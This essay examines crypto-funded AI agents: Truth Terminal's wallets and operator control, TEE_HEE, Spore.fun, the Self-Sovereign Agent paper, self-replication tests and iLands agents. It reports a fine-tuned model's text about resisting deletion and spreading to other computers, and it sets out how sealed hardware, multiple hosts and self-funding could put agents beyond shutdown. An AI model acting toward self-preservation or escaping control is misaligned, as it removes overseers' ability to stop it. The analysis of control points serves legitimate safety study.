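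Ayrey next wanted a model that could take his side of the conversation with Claude. He made one by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a small body of new text, in this case his exchanges with Claude. A mistake in his code gave far too much weight to messages that Claude had refused to go along with, so the new model learned to write like Ayrey at his most provocative. He compared it to himself as a teenage internet troll.

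Ayrey started with a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and fine-tuned it on about 500 megabytes of text, according to the introduction to Agnew's interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events*, a post on LessWrong, says he fine-tuned Claude Opus itself. That is probably a mistake, but it would matter if true, because Anthropic could then have cut off the bot's access to the model.

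Some of the new model's output was about not wanting Ayrey to delete it and wanting to get onto other computers. It's hard to conclude much from this, because the training text was full of talk about machine consciousness and the model would probably have produced such sentences whatever was going on inside it. But they affected Ayrey, who told Agnew that he had "a bit of an existential crisis" and gave the model an X account, in Pirate Wires' words, "so that it could plead its case to the world".

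### How a post reached X

The account opened on 17 June 2024, according to the LessWrong reconstruction, and posted fairly ordinary thoughts and jokes for two and a half weeks before the goatse material appeared.

A language model can continue the same text in many different ways, and each possible continuation is a branch. Ayrey told Agnew that he selects branches, picks out the interesting parts and has the model carry on from there. In July 2024 he said that the bot's tweets were its own, but that he filtered them before posting "to check for isms and infohazards", as International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported. (By "isms" he presumably meant racism, sexism and so on. An infohazard is information that could harm people who come across it.)

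By October, Ayrey was describing a less hands-on role. Ettinger reported in the Daily Dot article *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...* that Ayrey had the log-ins for the X account but did not post to it, and had deleted only two posts, both showing the goatse image. Ayrey also said he was watching the bot in real time to reinforce its learning.

It isn't clear whether every post still needed his approval by then. The two deletions suggest that some posts went out before he saw them. But he told Pirate Wires in 2025 that there were things he didn't let the bot tweet, so he was still filtering its posts in some way. The filtering was never very strict. In early July 2024, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, the account claimed to be sentient and accused Ayrey of having an affair.

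Descriptions of the bot as independent usually fail to distinguish writing a post from publishing it. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, an entry in a crypto encyclopedia, says that the bot generated its content "without human involvement", and Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), introducing their podcast episode *Truth Terminal*, also call it independent. Ayrey did not write the posts, as far as anyone has shown, but he chose which ones to publish, roughly as an editor does with a columnist. Some of the people who stressed the bot's independence also stood to gain from it. Kelly Ye, a portfolio manager with money at stake in the bot's favourite memecoin, told the crypto news site Unchained that the AI could promote the coin without paid influencers.

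Ayrey also influenced the bot less visibly, by deciding what it read. Its software passed the model other users' posts that mentioned the bot, and the model continued from them. When traders began flooding the account with talk of their tokens, the model's continuations filled with talk of tokens too. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that Ayrey said every one of the model's branches was now "coin shilling", meaning paid-sounding promotion, and that he would have to rethink how mentions worked. Ayrey eventually made a filter that reduced the bot's interactions with crypto accounts.

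### Andreessen's bitcoin

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the account's first few dozen followers. On 8 and 9 July 2024 he negotiated publicly with the bot. Its posts rejected the idea of his buying it, and Andreessen suggested a grant instead and asked what it needed. The bot's posts listed a computer processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for further tuning, and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", in case something reduced its ability to earn money. They also proposed a stipend for its creator.

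Andreessen agreed and on 9 July sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the account had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. Ayrey confirmed that the money had arrived. Ettinger gives the exact amount as 0.86643115 bitcoin and found that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of it through a series of other wallets by October. He couldn't tell whether the bot had any part in the transfers.

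According to *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an article on the Argentine news site MDZ, the model made up the first bitcoin address the bot posted, and any bitcoin sent there would have been lost. Ayrey noticed, created a real wallet, connected the bot's system to it and put the right address in the post. MDZ names no source for this. The story is at least plausible, because a usable address has to be derived from a private key, and a model that writes out something resembling an address has no key for it. If the story is true, the bot's first attempt to receive money would have failed without a human.

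### GOAT

In October the account was posting about "Goatseus Maximus", supposedly a new species of goatse. On 10 October somebody launched a memecoin of that name, with the ticker GOAT, on pump.fun, a website where anonymous users can create tokens on the Solana blockchain. Nearly everyone who has looked into the coin attributes it to an anonymous user, though viral posts that week claimed that the AI had created it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), a paper about users' long conversations with a language model on existential and spiritual themes, mentions the coin in passing and also attributes it to an anonymous user.

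Traders who had bought GOAT then tagged the bot until it discussed the token, and continued until it posted an official endorsement. GOAT's market capitalisation (the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price) soon rose from $4,000 at launch to $19 million. It passed $150 million by Monday 14 October and $250 million by that Wednesday, and later peaked at $1.3 billion.

Almost none of this belonged to the bot. On 12 October the account published a Solana wallet address, and fans and speculators sent it tokens, including 1.93 million GOAT. On 24 October GOAT was trading at 70 cents with a market capitalisation of $711 million, which implies a supply of about a billion tokens, so the bot's wallet held roughly 0.2 per cent. When people wrote that the AI was worth $150 million, its share was worth about $300,000.

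| Date | Contents of the wallets | Value on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2024 | Andreessen's bitcoin | about $50,000 |
| 15 October 2024 | GOAT and other gifts | about $300,000 |
| 16 October 2024 | GOAT and other gifts | just under $500,000 |
| 24 October 2024 | $1.4 million in GOAT, $8 million in other tokens | about $9.4 million |
| 23 January 2025 | Fartcoin left after a large sale | $7.4 million, not counting GOAT and the rest |

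GOAT accounted for little of the jump between 16 and 24 October. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a new token could send some to the bot, and people who checked the wallet would see the token's name. The wallet held more than 300 different tokens, most of them with no real value. The most valuable was SCOOP. Fans had gone through the old conversations between the two Claudes and found an outline of a memecoin that would give half its supply to a character called Tim. Somebody made the coin and sent that half to Truth Terminal.

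### Paper value and money that can be spent

The bot's SCOOP holdings were worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Even the lower figure is not a reliable estimate of what a seller would have received.

Steve Newman, who writes the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?*, explains why with an imaginary currency called Stevecoin. He issues 150,000,001 coins and persuades a friend to buy one for a dollar. At that price his remaining coins are worth $150 million, but nobody will pay him that much for them.

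Real memecoins have more than one buyer, but the difficulty is similar. Many trade through a pool, a blockchain program that holds both the token and money. The usual rule is that the two amounts multiplied together must stay the same, apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds 50 million tokens and $700,000. The price is $700,000 divided by 50 million, or 1.4 cents, so someone with 500 million tokens has $7 million on paper. If they sell all of them to the pool, it will hold 550 million tokens, and its money must fall to about $64,000 to keep the product the same. The seller receives about $636,000, or 9 per cent of the paper value, and the price collapses for everyone else.

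These figures are invented, but they show why half the supply of a new token can be worth far less than its market value suggests. The GOAT holding could be sold for closer to its market value, since it was a tiny fraction of a token that 40,000 people owned. The bitcoin could be sold for closer still, because a $50,000 sale doesn't affect bitcoin's price.

The best evidence that some of the fortune was real comes from Fartcoin, another token that the bot's posts inspired. At noon on 21 January 2025, Ayrey and the project's finance committee completed a private sale to an anonymous buyer, who had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that they had been discussing since the start of the month how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market.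 CryptoRank puts the sale at 15 million Fartcoin. At the $1.45 price of 23 January, that would be about $21.8 million, though a buyer who accepts limits on reselling normally pays less. About 5.1 million Fartcoin remained. (CryptoRank prints "5.1B", but its own dollar value works only with millions.)

Part of the proceeds then went into more GOAT, which turned some of the money back into paper.

### Who had the keys

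On 21 October 2024 Ayrey posted that the wallet "is managed by me". He promised to transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity and to leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to decide what to do with them. He disclosed that he personally had 1.25 million GOAT, all received as gifts, and that he had not traded any. At 70 cents each these would have been worth $875,000, so he had a large financial interest in the token as well as control of the bot that promoted it. He said that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity.

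Two days later the bot posted that it had no personal autonomy because it had no wallet. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, asked whether its human creator fully controlled its wallet, and offered to help set up one the bot could use itself. The bot replied by asking what species Russell was. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog, and the price of a memecoin called RUSSELL went up.

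The bot's post saying it had no wallet was false, since it had published an address eleven days earlier, but it was right that the bot could not spend anything from it. Ayrey's own statement is better evidence that it couldn't, because it made him answerable for the money. Blockworks also wrote that month that the bot had not yet been given the power to sign transactions. Allen and colleagues say only that an agent's wallet automates payments, and Truth Terminal's Solana wallet did not do even that.

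It is less certain whether the bot controlled the bitcoin wallet. MDZ reports that Ayrey gave the bot's system access to it, and that the system's first purchase was a $1,000 payment to Ayrey for an image-generating service. If so, the bot may have been able to spend up to $50,000 at some point. Ayrey could still have spent the money himself, because he made the wallet.

The publicity also attracted thieves. Someone in Australia took over Ayrey's own X account and used it to "rug" people, as Pirate Wires puts it, which means promoting a token, selling into the demand and leaving the buyers with worthless tokens. Ayrey said the hacker gambled the money away in online casinos. There is no report that the hacker got into the bot's wallet. But for a while the hacker could post as Ayrey to people who relied on his account to learn who controlled the bot, and could just as easily have announced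 that the bot was now free.

### The foundation

In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the bot's wallets and intellectual property. Pandey (2025) reports in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* that a review had found him legally responsible for all of it, and that he wanted to protect the project from outside interference. The foundation can hire staff, make grants and buy equipment, and it lets the bot enter contracts with the help of human custodians. Ayrey called the arrangement short-term and said the goal for 2025 was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity".

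"Independent" here means independent of outsiders. Custodians sign for the bot, and a committee decides what to do with its money. The Fartcoin sale the same week is an example. Jakobson's headline, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, presents Ayrey as the seller, and nobody has reported that the bot had a vote.

The table applies the usual checks to the bot before and after the announcement.

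| Control point | October 2024 | After January 2025 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Ayrey, who had his own copy of Llama | Ayrey and his research lab | Interview with Ayrey: moderate |
| Server | Ayrey and a hosting firm, Amazon by one account | Probably the same | MDZ, without a source: weak |
| Code and further training | Ayrey | Ayrey and his lab | His own description of the filters: moderate |
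| X account | Ayrey, X | Ayrey, X, perhaps the foundation | His admission that he had the log-ins: moderate |
| Approval of posts | Ayrey, though perhaps not for every post | The same | His statements, which vary: moderate |
| Solana wallet | Ayrey | The foundation's people, including Ayrey | His admission and the Fartcoin sale: moderate |

Ayrey could have stopped the bot by himself in October 2024, and nothing about the foundation suggests that he lost this ability. Moving assets into a foundation changes their legal owner without erasing anyone's copy of the private key, so Ayrey may still have been able to spend the money even where he no longer had the right to.

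Ayrey also used his control much more than ChaosGPT's operator did. He selected and filtered posts, adjusted what the bot read, and looked after its money. Truth Terminal is therefore a doubtful example of a released agent, and Ayrey told Agnew that it doesn't clearly fit the usual discussion of agents. The part of the project closest to a released agent is the Infinite Backrooms, where two models ran without him, but those models had no accounts or money.

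### The bot since 2025

Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, has since been trying to teach Truth Terminal better manners. It talks on a private forum with people who work on AI consciousness and child development. According to Pirate Wires, it has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. Ayrey hopes it will one day choose to invest in his company and sit on the board.

No public account up to October 2026 reports that the foundation has given the bot a key or that Ayrey has given up the server, so the goal of a sovereign entity in 2025 seems to have gone unmet. The most recent detailed account, from MDZ, describes an AI that still receives tokens from hopeful developers but can't spend any money. The bot can't spend because Ayrey made the Solana wallet and never connected it to the bot. MDZ blames the law instead, saying no legal system provides for such an owner, but any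 program with a private key can sign a payment, whether or not a court would recognise it as the owner.

### Did an AI talk people into giving it money?

A viral post by an account called AISafetyMemes described the case as the scenario that people worried about AI had always feared: a goal-driven language model manipulating people into giving it resources. The LessWrong reconstruction likewise treats it as a warning shot, a small failure that warns of larger ones, and says it shows that AI can manipulate markets. Ayrey encouraged this reading. In October 2024 he summed up the project partly as "misaligned language model persuades human", referring to himself, and he told Agnew that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf.

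Some of the facts fit. Andreessen sent money only after the bot's posts asked for it. GOAT rose when the bot endorsed it, and RUSSELL rose after the bot asked one odd question about a dog. Most strikingly, Ayrey opened an account and built tools for the bot after its text moved him. None of this required anyone to believe the bot was human.

The word "manipulates" is harder to justify, since it implies that the bot was steering people towards a result. Andreessen knew he was bargaining with a chatbot and, as the newsletter Brainworms USA reports, found the whole thing "hilarious". The bot had a plan for a token in July, with sales open only to people who had engaged with it enough, but that token never appeared, and it was a stranger who made GOAT. With GOAT, the traders did most of the manipulating, coaxing the bot into its endorsement and sending it tokens in the hope of a mention. According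 to Pirate Wires, the bot once tweeted about a token because somebody had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

Newman disagreed, arguing in mid-October 2024 that this was a story about crypto, not AI. In his view, an unrelated person had created the coin, and its market capitalisation was close to fictional. The $300,000, he wrote, came from people in an online subculture who found the bot funny and gave it money "as a lark", not from trading profits. He presumed that Ayrey had created the wallet, since a program that only posts on X cannot open one.

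Newman was right about the coin, the gifts and the wallet, and Ayrey confirmed the following week that he managed the wallet. Many of the gifts were advertising, so they were less playful than Newman thought. His point about paper value was fair for the $150 million headline figure and, as it turned out, for SCOOP, but the Fartcoin sale three months later showed that a substantial part of the gifts could be turned into money.

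Newman goes too far in claiming that the episode shows "very little about AI". An older program that posted random jokes would probably not have negotiated a grant from a billionaire or charmed its own maker into building it tools. The AI wrote text good enough to hold people's attention for months, but the evidence doesn't show that it used the attention to pursue anything. Its replies to Armstrong suggest that it didn't, since he twice offered it the one thing that would have given it some financial independence, and it talked about his dog instead.

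Newman quotes a commenter in a private forum who conceded that the bot was not very agentic but thought that a later version of the story could be nearly all AI. Newman agrees that this will happen someday, and objects only to treating Truth Terminal as if it already had. The agent in such a case would have to do what Ayrey did here, such as creating the wallet, signing the payments and deciding when to sell. Software that can do all of this existed well before late 2026, so whether a bot like this one gets to use it is mostly up to the operator.

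## Agents built so that nobody can stop them

Ayrey could have rewritten Truth Terminal's posts or shut the bot down at any time. Some developers saw this as a defect, since followers had no way to check that the posts came from the model. Nous Research compared such an agent to a puppet whose strings remain even if the puppeteer promises to let it move freely. It tried to remove this kind of control in an experiment with a Twitter account. Other developers have since tried to build agents that also pay their own bills and create new agents.

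### Giving up control for good

An operator can give up access to an agent's passwords by running the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is meant to be unable to read or alter. Software inside it can generate its own passwords and private keys, and if it never sends them out, no human has a copy. The seal also stops the operator from editing the agent's code and instructions.

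Sealing doesn't stop someone from cutting the power. To outlast any one machine, an agent has to run in several places, with independent suppliers. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes networks on which data centres and people with spare machines at home rent out computing power for cryptocurrency, with no central company deciding who may buy. If one supplier turns an agent away, the agent can move to another.

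The agent still has to pay its bills from its own income, perhaps from trading, freelance work or a token that people want to buy.

Suzuki's blockchain agent still depends on its operator's computer and keys, but Suzuki works out what would happen if its planned extensions, each of which looks modest by itself, were combined. If the agent could earn and spend money, its funder could no longer stop it by letting its balance run out. Sealed hardware, or a key divided among several parties, would prevent the operator from withholding what the agent needs for its next step. A committee would replace the one person who signs its input data, and a method of deriving new keys from old ones would let it reproduce. The combined agent would fund and copy itself, and no single person could halt it, though it would still need the blockchain to keep running. Suzuki therefore wants a way to pause the agent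 by vote before anyone adds earning or reproduction.

### TEE_HEE and its seven days

The Nous Research agent, TEE_HEE, dates from 2024. Its sealed software took over an email account and an X account that humans had set up, replaced both passwords with ones it had generated, and then posted every 30 minutes. X assumes that a person controls each account, so the developers had to close every route by which that person could get back in. Giving the agent its own wallet was much easier, because the software only had to generate an Ethereum private key and keep it sealed inside. Nous Research thinks this is why people regard cryptocurrency as the natural money for agents.

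As soon as the X password changed, the hardware issued an attestation containing the name of the account. Anyone could compare this with the published code and check that the code gave the developers no way to post. The proof depends on nobody having tampered with the processor. The builders said they could pull the plug on the single machine running the agent, which suggests they had physical access to it, or at least rented it from someone who did. The researchers who forged attestations in autumn 2025 needed physical access to do so.

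After seven days, the software would reveal the credentials, and the administrator could then recover the accounts or pass them on to another AI. Nous Research doesn't mention releasing the wallet key, so the builders may have permanently given up any ether in that wallet.

During the seven days, no human could make TEE_HEE post something or delete what it had posted. The builders could still switch it off, X could suspend it, and OpenRouter could refuse its requests to the model. An operator can therefore lose the ability to redirect an agent and still be able to stop it. This was enough for the experiment, which was meant to prove who was writing the posts, but keeping the agent running against opposition would have required far more.

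### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and his team at Phala Network, which rents out sealed hardware, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. They were trying to make agents survive, reproduce or die according to how much they earned. Each agent ran on ElizaOS, a popular open-source program for building agents, and had a settings file that served as its genes.

A new agent launched a memecoin on pump.fun, generated the credentials for its own X account inside sealed hardware, and began promoting the coin. It used its own funds to pay Phala for computing. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software copied the agent's settings, randomly changed some of them, such as how often it posted, and gave the offspring its own wallet and coin. An agent that missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself and leave its remaining money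 to a common fund. Humans could buy the coins, talk to the agents and vote on proposed changes to their genes, but the project allowed only AIs to create AIs.

Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made between January and April 2025, of which 16,268 were replies to other accounts. They also traced the agents' coins and money on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each.

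| Generation | Agents born | Alive in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (Adam and Eve) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

All 13 descendants were gone within five months of the launch. On 18 May 2025 the original agent's coin had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

The descendants failed because the market was hostile, so nobody had to shut them down. The wallets that paid for new coins were public, so traders known as snipers could watch them and buy most of a coin's early supply as soon as it appeared. Ordinary buyers then stayed away. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", but that can't be true if the original agent survived, so they probably mean the first attempts to launch offspring. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven trial launches and kept the one with the fewest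 snipers. Users complained that this was unfair, and a later version released a coin's address only once its early buyers looked genuine.

The agents were also easy to influence. Everything people said to them on X went into their memory and shaped later posts, and trolls found they could get an agent to repeat an insult by posting it often enough. Adam and Eve started with identical code, but when a developer proposed letting the community add genes to their offspring, Adam rejected the idea in its posts and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' different memories and the randomness of language models, not to intention. Tong, a human, then turned the agents' posts into policy by writing a memo that gave the two family lines different rules.

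Developers intervened in Spore.fun, although Phala advertises that its agents evolve "without human intervention". According to the study, they rewrote the launch process twice to keep the offspring alive and had a kill switch that could end any agent. Hu and Rong ask whether the agents were living in the wild or in a "digital terrarium". Their evidence is strongest on births and coin prices, which anyone can check on the blockchain, and weaker on the agents' independence, since much of that evidence comes from the developers. They also repeat the false claim that Truth Terminal issued GOAT, a coin that a stranger issued.

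### Self-sovereign agents

Neither experiment produced an agent that could manage without its makers. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, published in April 2026, sets out what one would need. It defines such an agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and can plan and act through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. The agent must have four properties:

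- *Operational independence*: it performs tasks without a human overseeing them in real time.
- *Resource autonomy*: it gets and spends enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed sponsor.
- *Persistence*: it can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability*: it changes its tools and strategies when conditions change.

The paper arranges these into four levels. At Level 1 a human pays for everything and can end the agent by closing its accounts. Level 2 begins when the agent's expected revenue *E*[*R*] covers its operating cost over the same period:

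*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

The last term is the money wasted on failed attempts. At Level 3 the agent can replace copies of itself faster than others can remove them, and at Level 4 it can also rewrite its own methods.

Two figures in the paper give a sense of how close Level 2 might be. One developer claimed on LinkedIn that an agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. The makers of the model MiniMax M2.5 reported that running it could cost about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous work. That would leave about $32 for servers, tools and failed attempts. But the figures come from different systems, and the revenue figure is only a social media boast. Harder work pays better, but in a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, leading agents completed only about 2.5 per cent to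 a professional standard. Newer models may well do better.

The paper's condition for Level 3 is that copies appear faster than others take them down. Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days on average, and hosts close each copy after an average of 20 days. The expected number of copies then grows by about 5 per cent a day and doubles every two weeks. If closures happen independently, a line starting from one copy still has a one in two chance of dying out, which is the takedown rate divided by the copying rate. For a line starting from three copies, the chance is one in eight.

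Copies of an agent often don't shut down independently of one another. If they all use the same model company or draw on the same wallet, one decision can end them all, however fast they multiply. Spore.fun's agents all used the same language model and rented computing from Phala's network. Even without a shared shutdown, the family had 13 births and 13 deaths by May 2025.

An agent need not reach the levels in order. Marta's invented agent had three hosts and a wallet that she had filled, so it had some of the persistence of Level 3 but not the income of Level 2.

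*Self-Sovereign Agent* concedes that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when it appeared, but calls them a near-term possibility. To the objection that developers have no reason to build something they can't control, it answers that independence protects an agent from platforms that suspend accounts or change their rules. This treats independence from platforms and independence from the developer as the same thing. A developer who wants profit gains from an agent that X can't silence, but not from one that keeps all the money. The paper's discussion of offspring supports this distinction, since it expects agents that share a wallet with their developer to appear first, and a developer who shares an agent's only wallet can empty it.

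Its other, stronger answer is that some people will release independent agents as experiments or for ideological reasons, much as people released Bitcoin. TEE_HEE and Spore.fun were small steps in that direction by people with roughly these motives.

### Agents nobody can shut down, and what they leave behind

Allen and colleagues use a stricter term, "unstoppable autonomous agents", for agents that cannot be shut down. In their account, someone could deploy such an agent to persist, perhaps maliciously, or an agent built to serve customers could escape and copy itself. A self-sovereign agent only has to be difficult for any one actor to shut down, so a group of hosts acting together might still end it. An unstoppable agent would survive that too. After 12 August, Marta's agent came close to the persistence that *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes, but it was never unstoppable, because its three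 hosts could have agreed to close their servers.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) examines the damage such agents could do. In its example, an agent is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and it launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

*Autonomy* means that others may be unable to stop or undo what the agent does. No bank can reverse the victims' payments, and usually nobody can delete the contract. *Anonymity* means that investigators may be unable to connect the scheme to the agent, or even tell that an agent rather than a person is behind it. *Automaticity* means that a smart contract pays out by itself when its conditions are met, so the agent can hire suppliers or accomplices who have no reason to trust it and may not know what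 it is.

Much of the harm in this example comes from the contract, so shutting down the agent would leave the pyramid scheme running and collecting money. Someone judging a real case should therefore ask separately who can stop the agent and who can stop what it has already started.

Marino and Juels acknowledge that blockchains are subject to some controls. Exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money check identities, issuers of stablecoins can freeze them, and some contracts include an emergency stop. Public records also help investigators. Human fraudsters have run pyramid schemes on blockchains for years, but Marino and Juels argue that agents can work at a much larger scale, make mistakes and pursue goals nobody gave them. That seems a fair reason to expect more such schemes, though a fraudster's contract is just as hard to delete as an agent's. The difference is that when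 an agent has no reachable operator, there may be nobody to arrest. Allen and colleagues raise the same problem for financial regulation, which mostly works by finding whoever operates a service.

### When the operator dies

An operator may also disappear without meaning to give up control. Hu and Fangting call an agent "feralized" if it carries on after its owner has died or lost the keys, or after the organisation that owned it has stopped holding votes. The agent goes on trading, but nobody checks it or corrects its mistakes. Over the years, replacement models and accumulated memories alter its behaviour, and the behaviours that last are those that keep money coming in. Hu and Fangting compare these agents to domestic animals that go wild, which don't turn back into their wild ancestors and do damage because they are good at surviving. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill more than a billion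 birds a year in the United States.

They argue that such an agent cannot die. It freezes only when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction, and anyone can revive it by topping up the wallet, even decades later.

They then imagine a technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent on the Ethereum blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir, and they work through possible attacks on it. In one, criminals bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, then take over her agents. A rule that transfers a valuable agent on its owner's death also gives the heir a reason to kill the owner. Stricter checks help until an agent obtains false papers identifying it as human and inherits ownership of itself.

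This is design fiction, and nobody has reported a real case. Hu and Fangting say that the infrastructure is not hypothetical and cite Spore.fun, but its developers were alive and had a kill switch. Reviving an agent decades later is also much more plausible for a small program stored on a blockchain, which can wait indefinitely for funds, than for a language model. Allen and colleagues explain that a language model is far too large to run on a blockchain because every computer in the network would have to repeat its calculations. It has to run on rented or private machines, and a host that stops receiving rent will eventually wipe the disk. Adding money to the agent's wallet would then revive it only if somebody had kept a copy of the software and started it again.

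How long an agent outlives its operator depends mostly on who pays its bills. If Marta had died in June 2026, the hosting charge on her card would have failed once her bank closed the account, and the agent would have stopped soon afterwards. If she had died in early July, when the bills were already being paid from the agent's wallet, it could have run until the end of April 2027. Her heirs could have stopped it only by finding her certificate before 12 August or by persuading all three hosts to act. Suzuki's agent would hardly outlive its operator, because it can't run without the operator's computer.

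### What can still stop them

The table compares the two real projects with an agent that meets the whole definition in *Self-Sovereign Agent*.

| Control point | TEE_HEE, first seven days | Spore.fun, early 2025 | Fully self-sovereign agent (none known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | OpenRouter, the model's host | Whoever served the one model they all used | Nobody, with a downloaded model |
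| Server | Builders | Phala's network | Many hosts, only by acting together |
| Code and instructions | Nobody | Developers, at least for new launches | The agent's own software |
| X account | X | X | X, if it uses one |
| Wallet keys | Sealed software | Sealed software, according to the developers | The agent's software; issuers can freeze stablecoins |
| Emergency stop | The power plug | Developers' kill switch | None |

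The model supplier is the easiest control point to remove, though a downloaded model needs a larger server.

Hardware makers are harder to avoid, and sealing an agent gives them some of the power it takes from the operator. An attestation is only convincing because it leads back to a key belonging to the manufacturer, which was Intel in TEE_HEE's case. If Intel stopped vouching for a type of processor, an agent already running on one would keep running. But if the agent was designed to hand its secrets only to copies that pass attestation, it could no longer move to a new machine of that type.

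Platforms can do less, but that may be enough against an agent that depends on attention. When Hu and Rong wrote, X limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day and required anyone using its developer tools to verify a phone number. In April 2025 it also banned "inauthentic" accounts and behaviour, a rule broad enough to cover most of what Spore.fun's agents did. Without X the agents could still have traded, but few people would have heard of their coins.

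Running out of money is the most likely end for most of these agents. Spore.fun's agents got their money from speculators, who can lose interest overnight. Steadier income, such as pay for freelance work, would make an agent subject to the rules of the marketplaces where that work is sold, many of which check identities.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* replies that control by companies and governments can make such agents rarer but can't prevent them. This is probably right about what is possible, since there is some way round each control point. But an agent has to get round all of them at once and keep doing so while its opponents adapt, and no agent is known to have managed that.

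### How well agents can copy themselves

The last defence is that the agent may not be competent enough. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to make money, buy more computing power with it, install and improve itself on new systems, and notice when a strategy has failed. An agent does not have to break out of its developer's control to meet this definition, because a thief may already have released the model. The definition therefore also suits agents released on purpose, whose operators have given them the model.

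Researchers have mostly tested only some of the abilities that would make an agent hard to stop. *SOCK* (2025), a set of self-replication tests, ran agents in small isolated environments and allowed one generation of copies per task. It left out earning money and buying computing power because these are hard to simulate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of whether agents will copy themselves when they have to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of it.

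According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), success rates in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The institute saw no agent try to replicate spontaneously, but agents in other controlled tests have tried, usually after something in the situation prompted them.

Allen and colleagues still describe copying onto outside infrastructure as "out of reach", which was reasonable given the 2025 evidence but is too strong for late 2026. They rely on work by Black and colleagues, who found that agents could do many of the separate tasks but not the whole sequence, and had particular trouble with the identity checks that cloud companies impose on new customers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* demonstrates agents copying themselves in a chain across machines in different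 places, which they reached by hacking instead of becoming customers. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), agents also spread by themselves through an isolated test network, although individual attempts often failed. Identity checks also don't stop an agent that rents from suppliers who accept cryptocurrency and don't ask who is paying.

These scores matter less than they appear to for an agent that someone has released on purpose, because the operator can do the difficult part in advance. Marta rented the servers and set up the software that replaced failed copies, so her agent needed no skill at replication, and a much weaker model would have lasted as long. Its own abilities would matter only if all three hosts turned it away and it had to find a fourth without her.

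## Agents their operators left unattended in 2026

The real agents that bothered strangers in 2026 were much easier to stop than Marta's invented one, which she spent months putting out of reach. They ran on ordinary accounts and servers that somebody could have switched off in minutes, but nobody was checking closely what they did.

### iLands and its token budget

iLands is a website where people can create an AI agent without writing code. A company called PawLogic opened it to the public on 27 July 2026, and by 25 September the site claimed more than 81,000 active agents, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026), which summarises a report in the journal Nature. Inc. Russia, working from the same report, explains that the user gives each agent an avatar, a name, a purpose and a personality. The agents run on models from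 several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

Each agent has a balance of tokens, the platform's own unit of account, which are neither cryptocurrency nor the fragments of text that a language model processes. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer who had received several emails from the agents, looked into the system and reposted an explanation by PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang (Smith, 2026). About 1,000 tokens pay for a dollar's worth of computing. A new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. The average agent spends about 230 a day, or 23 cents, and at that rate the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days. The agent can earn more by selling what it makes or doing paid tasks, and its user can buy it tokens. If the balance reaches zero, the agent goes into "Deep Rest", from which it can recover.

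When Tang wrote, 173 of more than 27,000 agents, under one per cent, were in Deep Rest. The others were not necessarily supporting themselves, since many were probably too new to have run out and Tang said the company was covering much of the computing cost. Inc. Russia reports his estimate that users buy about 80 per cent of the tokens.

By early August the agents were using email to look for customers. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of their offers, including checking an article's facts for $20, pointing out small errors in out-of-print maps and describing footage from exposed surveillance cameras. DB Pro, a software company, heard from two agents after its founder mentioned the product in an online discussion with more than a thousand comments. One offered research on competitors, and the other criticised the company's prices and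 offered help with marketing.

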